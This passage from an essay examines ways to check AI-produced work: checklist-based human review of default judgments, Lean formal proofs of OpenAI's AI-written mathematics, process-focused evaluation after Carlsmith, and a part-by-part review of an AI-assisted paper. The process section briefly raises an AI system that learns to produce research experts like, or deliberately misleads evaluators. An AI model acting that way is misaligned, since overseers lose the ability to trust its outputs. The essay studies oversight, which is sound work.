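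*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

Asking a reviewer whether a claim is "good enough" invites a general impression. California law is more specific, and the researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to arrange its rules into seven requirements. For example, the file must contain a sworn declaration, and the creditor must state the date of the last payment, support it with evidence, and have sued within four years of that date. Each requirement has its own small reference standard.

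The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then gave each student 12 cases, with ten minutes per case. One randomly chosen group had only the list of requirements to work from. The other group also saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the case file that the students could check.

| Requirement | Accuracy of students alone | With AI recommendations |
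|---|---|---|
| Last payment recent enough, with evidence | 78% | 88% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% |
| Request no larger than the original claim | 90% | 91% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% |

On average, the recommendations raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%. Small errors on single requirements add up over a case. If students' errors on the seven requirements were independent, a student working alone would get all seven right in about 42% of cases, and a student using the AI system in about 63%.

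These students did better with their assistant than the online workers in the study by Shi and colleagues did with theirs. They accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly, but they caught most of the AI system's mistakes. The quotations probably helped, because a student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can open the page and check the date without judging the AI system's reasoning.

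Both groups used the same list, so the experiment measures the value of the AI recommendations, not of splitting the review. The evidence for splitting is indirect. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in one sample, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The students who worked through the list without AI recommendations rejected 8 of the 11 cases with such defects in their own sample. Worledge and colleagues think the list may have helped, but the students also had more than twice as long per case as the court's attorneys.

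Splitting a review into parts doesn't make every part as easy as matching two codes. The trained assistants who labeled the cases agreed on the last-payment requirement 88% of the time, which is good but still leaves a lot of disagreement for a question that seems to be about a date. The chain of ownership was harder for the students because they had to follow the debt from one buyer to the next. Only six of the cases they reviewed had a defect there, and both groups caught half of them.

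The accuracy figures also show where a second person is most useful. In 100 cases, a perfect second check would correct about three errors on the sworn declaration and about 22 on the last-payment requirement. If two people review the whole file, the second spends much of their time on parts that the first almost never gets wrong.

The bigger limitation is that somebody has to write the list. In Los Angeles, legislators had already decided what a creditor must show, and lawyers spent several rounds turning those requirements into instructions. A company that wants a similar list for safety arguments must first decide what a good argument contains. It can do that once, with its best people and plenty of time, and ordinary reviewers can then use the list repeatedly. But two reviewers who follow the list will both miss a defect that nobody thought to include, or one that appears only when the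 parts are considered together.

### Formal proof

A program can check a mathematical proof when someone writes the statement and proof in Lean, a programming language. It checks that each step follows from what came before, and the check fails if a step is missing. Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect the result.

AI systems now produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". In October it released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and an advisory group of mathematicians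 that it consulted has not endorsed the findings.

About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers soon found problems elsewhere. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but worries about the majority that Lean has not checked.

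Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of their favorite problems, according to Infobae. A second colleague who couldn't understand it either would have nothing to add, but Lean can check a proof that neither of them understands.

But Lean checks only the statement that somebody typed in, which may not be the statement people care about. Suppose a bank wants proof that a customer's account can never go below zero, and a programmer declares the balance to be a *natural number* (0, 1, 2 and so on). Natural numbers are never negative, and in Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. Lean will therefore accept a correct proof for any program, including one that lets customers withdraw a million dollars they don't have, so the proof doesn't show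 that the program prevents overdrafts.

A milder version of this happened with OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch probably does not invalidate the result, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Still, a reviewer who approved the paper because the Lean proof had passed would have relied on a check of a proof that did not match it.

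People therefore still have to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with what they meant. This is much less work than reading the proof, and it suits two people. Each could translate the formal statement into ordinary language without seeing the paper, and they could then compare their translations with each other and with the paper's claim. Both need to know Lean and the subject, which few people do. They should also have Lean list the assumptions the proof relies on, which will show whether the proof leaves a step unproved.

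Formal proof can't establish whether a theorem is interesting, and most research reports don't center on a theorem. A company can use formal proof to check software if it can write down exactly what the program should do, but not to show that a drug trial measured the right symptom.

### Judging the process instead of the output

People often trust work they can't check because they know how it was made. Passengers, for example, don't inspect the engine before boarding. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines a piece of work, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines whatever produced it.

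Carlsmith describes two sources of evidence about the process for AI systems. One is behavior. Researchers test a system on tasks where they can judge its work well, and try to learn how it will behave on tasks where they can't. The other is transparency, meaning methods for seeing what happens inside the system. He thinks studying a system's behavior could be very powerful even without much transparency, if people can rule out that the system is deliberately misleading them.

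This helps a two-person rule because a few specialists could spend months evaluating a system, and then two ordinary reviewers would only have to confirm that a given report came from the approved version, with the approved settings and data. The reviewers would be comparing against a reference standard, and the arrangement resembles the Air Force's practice of having specialists certify a procedure before anyone uses it.

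The specialists still face a hard question, however. A system that does well on easy research problems, where experts can tell good work from bad, may have learned to do good research, or it may have learned to produce research that experts like. The results look the same on the easy problems but differ on the hard ones, where nobody can tell good work from bad. Deciding whether the tests distinguish the two takes expertise in how AI systems learn as well as in the subject. The specialists are better placed to decide this, but the company still depends on their being right.

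If reviewers wrongly approve a process, the mistake affects everything the process produces. Bowkis and colleagues see this danger in relying on many copies of one research agent. Approving outputs one at a time at least gives reviewers many chances to notice something odd.

A track record can also help show whether a second review is needed. If a share *q* of a system's outputs are bad, the chance that *k* audited outputs are all good is (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *k* is about 3/*q*. In Lijo's experiment, checking every line was worth the time only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong, so about 67 clean audits would justify skipping the review. The drafting system, Claude Haiku 5.5, produced 140 briefs without a mistake of its own, which by the same formula puts its error rate below about 2.1%.

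Those audits were easy because the filings contained the right answers. If a company could tolerate only one bad output in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 audits that found no bad outputs, each done by someone able to recognize one. The result would also apply only to that system and that kind of task.

### One research report, part by part

Lijo's own paper is a good report to try these methods on. Claude Opus 5.5 helped him search the literature, check the cited numbers, write the code, run the experiment and draft the text. Lijo reviewed all of it and takes responsibility for it. He has published the code, logs, data and the plan he fixed before the main run, so a reviewer has much more to work with than in most AI-written reports.

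If a company wants two people to approve the paper before it changes how it uses AI reviewers, it should first choose people with different expertise, perhaps a statistician and someone who has run experiments on language models. It should then test both on other papers with planted errors and deletions before they review this one. If it adds an AI reviewer, it should avoid Claude, because Claude models wrote the briefs, reviewed them and helped write the paper, and another one may well share their blind spots.

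The company can then divide the paper into parts:

| Part of the paper | What two people can compare | What remains judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Company figures | The data with the printed SEC filings | Whether the planted mistakes resemble real ones |
| Results of the experiment | The reported numbers with the logs and the code's output | Whether a lookup is a fair measure of checking |
| Hypotheses | The results table with the plan fixed beforehand | Whether any departure from the plan matters |
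| Results quoted from other studies | Each number with its source | Whether the studies are similar enough to compare |
| Mathematical proofs | Each step with the one before, perhaps in Lean | Whether the assumptions describe real reviewers |
| Claims to be new | The paper's descriptions with the works it cites | Whether the search missed something |
| Main conclusion | Almost nothing | Whether the experiment supports it |

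The middle column is worth the effort. Much of it is arithmetic, and most of the arithmetic is correct. The paper reports escaped errors in the two misinformed groups as 22.5% and 17.5% of 40 briefs, or nine and seven, which matches the total of 16 it gives elsewhere. Lijo also compared the data for 30 companies with their printed statements, and every figure matched.

The results table lists hypotheses H1 to H7 without H5, and experiments E1 to E6 without E4. Lijo also reran 23 trials after fixing a fault but counts 24 superseded sessions. Both discrepancies may have ordinary explanations, since a trial can involve more than one session and the missing numbers may belong to a larger study he has planned. But a missing hypothesis is the sort of omission that all 11 of Litvak's systems overlooked, and anyone can look for it in the published plan. That plan is in Lijo's own repository, not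 an outside registry, so the reviewers also have to decide how far to trust its date.

A reviewer who checks only a proof's algebra can miss a problem with its assumptions. One of the proofs concerns a worker who checks an AI system's drafts for the ideal length of time. It shows that, as long as the drafts are bad enough to be worth checking, the share that still contain an error afterwards is the same however good the system is. Lean could probably confirm the algebra. But the proof assumes that some chance of a miss remains however long the worker searches, and as Lijo himself points out, nine lookups found every error in the experiment.

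The main conclusion needs the most judgment. Lijo interprets the result as over-trust, meaning that the reviewer believed the drafter was better than it was and so let errors through. But at an error rate of 3%, with ten hours lost per error, skipping the review loses an average of 18 minutes per brief, while a full check takes 27. Given the numbers in its instructions, the reviewer was right not to do a full check, although a single lookup would have been slightly better than none. Lijo accepts that a reviewer that acts on those numbers is following instructions. So the experiment may show that AI reviewers trust too easily, or only that a company shouldn't put false error rates in its prompts, and these would call for different changes. Someone who has written such prompts for a living would probably raise this question, while a statistician could confirm every number in the paper without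 doing so.
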